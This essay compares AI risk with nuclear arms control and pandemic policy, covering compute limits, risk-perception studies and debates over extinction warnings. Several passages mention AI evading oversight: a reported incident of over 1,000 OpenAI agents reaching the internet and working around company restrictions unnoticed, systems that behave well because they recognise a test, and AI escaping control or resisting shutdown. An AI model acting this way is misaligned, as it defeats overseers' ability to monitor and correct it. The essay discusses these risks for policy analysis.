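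Inspectors could count chips instead, since training a leading model takes a very large number. But a limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. Suppose every year better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability. After five years, a company could stay within the limit and still build a system that would have needed 32 times that much computing power when the limit was set. Bomb designs also improve, but a kilogram of plutonium doesn't become more explosive in this way.

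Companies can't always see what their own AI systems are doing. According to Sanders's office, over 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. If a developer with full access can miss this, an outside inspector who visits occasionally could easily miss it too.

Nuclear deterrence is only partly a model for managing AI risk. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. That could restrain a government, but an AI system that had escaped control would have no cities to threaten. AI could also undermine existing nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers,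 or make a missile defence nearly perfect. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts. Even if they did, a government that feared losing its deterrent might be quicker to fire in a crisis.

The benefits make a strict ban more costly than it was for nuclear weapons. A country can have nuclear power stations without having bombs, whereas a model that is good at designing medicines may also be good at designing pathogens. Suppose, as an invented example, that a one-year pause delayed medical advances that would save a million lives a year. Counting only people alive now, the pause would be worth it if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than:

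1 million / 8 billion = 0.0125%

That is a low bar for anyone who accepts the AI experts' estimate of 3%, because the pause would have to remove only about 1/240 of the risk. With the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, it would have to remove about 1/30. Either way, the answer depends on whether the pause would make AI any safer, and we can't learn that by comparing AI with nuclear war.

### The case for the nuclear analogy

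The nuclear comparison works best as a description of rivalry between states. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race to superintelligence, and two of them, being overtaken by a rival and getting into a war unintentionally, are familiar from earlier arms races. In an AI race, as in a nuclear one, each side may build something it would rather nobody had because it fears the other will build it first.

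Enemies have also reached arms control agreements in such a situation. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. They didn't have to trust each other or share an ideology. If Chinese and American leaders both came to believe that superintelligence would escape their control, they would have a similar reason to agree. Only a few factories make the most advanced AI chips, so governments could monitor the chips much as they monitor enriched uranium.

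A ban on superintelligence might be easier than a ban on nuclear weapons in one respect, because nobody has superintelligence yet. Countries are reluctant to give up weapons they already have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and that inequality has caused resentment ever since.

The comparison is weakest on the third danger that Rendall and colleagues describe, the loss of control. A nuclear warhead has no aims, and people have always feared what other people would do with it. Whoever wins a race to superintelligence could lose control of it and be ruined along with everyone else. This difference arguably strengthens the case for a treaty, provided that governments believe in the danger. If they don't, they will see only the benefits of winning. Trump told the UN that the US was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there.

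Dangerous AI systems are also harder to define than nuclear explosions, which everyone can recognise. The Sanders bill would ban systems that surpass human intelligence or could overthrow governments, and those with dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown. A regulator would have to decide which systems those are before anyone had seen them display these abilities.

There may also be less time to reach an agreement on AI. Countries took 12 years after Hiroshima to set up the IAEA and 23 to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If superintelligence is about five years away, as David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, negotiators would have to work several times faster. The nuclear institutions also didn't stop every country from building a bomb. North Korea joined the treaty, left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

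### The case for the pandemic analogy

A pandemic can start without anyone intending it. A single careless laboratory can endanger the whole world, the damage grows as the pathogen copies itself, and a few days' warning can make a great difference. The same could be true of an AI system that escaped from a company and spread across computer networks. Someone who fears accidents more than attacks will therefore learn more from public health than from nuclear deterrence.

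When Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, it loosely modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use, under which more dangerous pathogens require stricter containment. Anthropic borrowed the rule of matching precautions to dangers, which a company can apply to one model at a time without comparing the size of the risks from AI and pandemics.

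Public health also offers ways to limit harm after prevention has failed. Health services track outbreaks, share samples and stockpile medicines without knowing which disease will come next. The equivalents for AI would include reporting incidents, fixing software flaws quickly and making sure hospitals and power grids can run without AI. These measures help against both criminals using AI and an AI system that nobody controls.

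Unlike a virus, an AI system might behave well because it recognised that it was being tested, so a clean result would be weaker evidence than a negative test for a disease. People also wouldn't become immune to such a system, whereas survivors of an epidemic often become immune to the disease.

International public health isn't a reassuring precedent either, because a government that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and tourism and so has a motive to delay. A company that reports an escaped AI model similarly risks lawsuits and lost customers. The fast reporting Altman requests would probably require legal protection for those who report, or penalties for those who don't.

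### AI as a normal technology

Some people reject both analogies. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the critics of extinction probabilities, argued that electricity and the internet are better comparisons. They distinguish between inventing an ability and putting it to use. Companies may improve their models quickly, but hospitals, courts and factories take decades to change their habits, which gives people time to find faults and write rules.

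They think the nuclear comparison does harm because it leads governments to restrict who may have the technology. In their view, such restrictions would be hard to enforce, since knowledge of how to build models is widespread and costs keep falling. Restrictions would also concentrate power in a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding misuse and accidents from any source.

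Their argument is strongest against people who treat AI as one weapon with one owner. A bank and a hospital use AI in different ways and need different rules for it, as they do for electricity. The measures they prefer are worth having even if their view of superintelligence is wrong. These measures also overlap with much of what the pandemic analogy recommends.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that society will have time to correct its mistakes. Slow adoption by hospitals offers little protection from an AI system that spreads by itself, or from one person who uses AI to make a virus. The incidents of summer 2026 happened inside AI companies, where adoption is fastest. But no one was killed, so the incidents also fit the view that people find and fix such faults before they become disasters. Which interpretation is right depends on whether future failures will stay small enough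 to learn from.

### How people react to the comparison

Comparing AI with nuclear war also changes how people feel about AI. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, summarises studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities. Two groups of qualities explained most of the differences in their ratings. One was dread, which people feel towards hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. The other was unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, invisible and slow to show their effects.

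Dread mattered most for policy, because the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' risk ratings instead followed the number of deaths they expected in a year. In one study, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

Slovic's results suggest why speakers compare AI to nuclear war. AI is unfamiliar to most people, but it is also useful and often pleasant, so it doesn't naturally inspire dread. Comparing it to nuclear weapons, which people dread more than almost anything else, makes listeners feel some of that dread about AI. Support for strict regulation may then rise even if listeners learn nothing about how likely or severe the danger is. Comparing AI to pandemics has less of this effect, since most people now remember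 surviving one.

Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote the best-known guidelines on risk comparisons in 1988, in a manual for managers of chemical plants. They sorted comparisons into five ranks by how well they expected the public to receive them. The top rank compares a risk with the same risk at another time, with an official standard, or with a different estimate of the same risk, while the bottom rank compares unrelated risks, such as living near a factory and driving a car. Comparing AI to nuclear war would fall at or near the bottom.

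However, the manual was written for a different situation. A manager who tells worried neighbours that driving is more dangerous seems to be belittling their concern, and they resent it, whereas people who compare AI with nuclear war want their listeners to worry more. The ranking itself is also in some doubt, because when Emilie Roth and colleagues tested it in 1990, people's judgements of which comparisons were acceptable did not match the manual's predictions.

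The advice is still useful to a regulator or an AI company. A company could report how much a safeguard reduced the success rate of dangerous requests, or compare the chance of a serious failure with a government limit. American nuclear regulators similarly aim to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. People could use such figures to judge whether the risk was falling and whether it was acceptable, which they can't do after hearing that AI is like a bomb.

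Polls suggest that the public ranks the threats differently than most forecasters do. In spring 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list of five, and 42% chose nuclear war while only 4% chose AI. The Oxford participants and the superforecasters both considered AI several times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Yet a few weeks after the survey, a majority of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement. The public's ranking may have changed since, because many people first heard of extinction odds during the arguments of September 2026.

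People who agree with a warning don't necessarily act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between the warning and their own lives. Based on a test of messages on 1,063 people, the paper recommends talking about nearer harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Some of its writers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have practical reasons to want an effective message. But campaigning about jobs may lead to laws about jobs, which would do little to prevent a loss of control over AI.

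### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Guterres warned in his 2023 briefing that new fears about AI must not distract from the damage that digital technology was already doing. Many researchers who study bias, surveillance and working conditions have gone further, arguing that talk of extinction does distract people and that it suits companies that would rather discuss the distant future than their current products.

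Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks.

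Reading the catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but left their concern about bias, misinformation and lost jobs as high as before. If talk of extinction distracted people from these present harms, that concern should have fallen. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about extinction.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this as one case of a general rule, that people who come to worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about the others too. It also notes that Hoes called the extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, which makes it harder to suspect her of wanting to defend them. Hoes was more careful than the post in the University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

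Her caution is justified, because the experiments measured how much people worry, not how they use limited time or money. Someone can worry about two problems at once, but a parliament that spends a month on one bill can't spend the same month on another. The participants also read only a few headlines once, while the critics have years of news coverage in mind. A survey of the public also can't test the claim about companies, because that claim concerns lobbying.

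The record of governments is mixed. The EU adopted its AI Act after von der Leyen quoted the warning about extinction, but most of the act deals with ordinary uses of AI such as hiring and policing. Sunak promised that his new institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. In February 2025, under a later government, it became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would no longer focus on bias. The critics had feared this kind of loss, although the reason ministers gave was the need to concentrate on national security and crime, not the risk of extinction.
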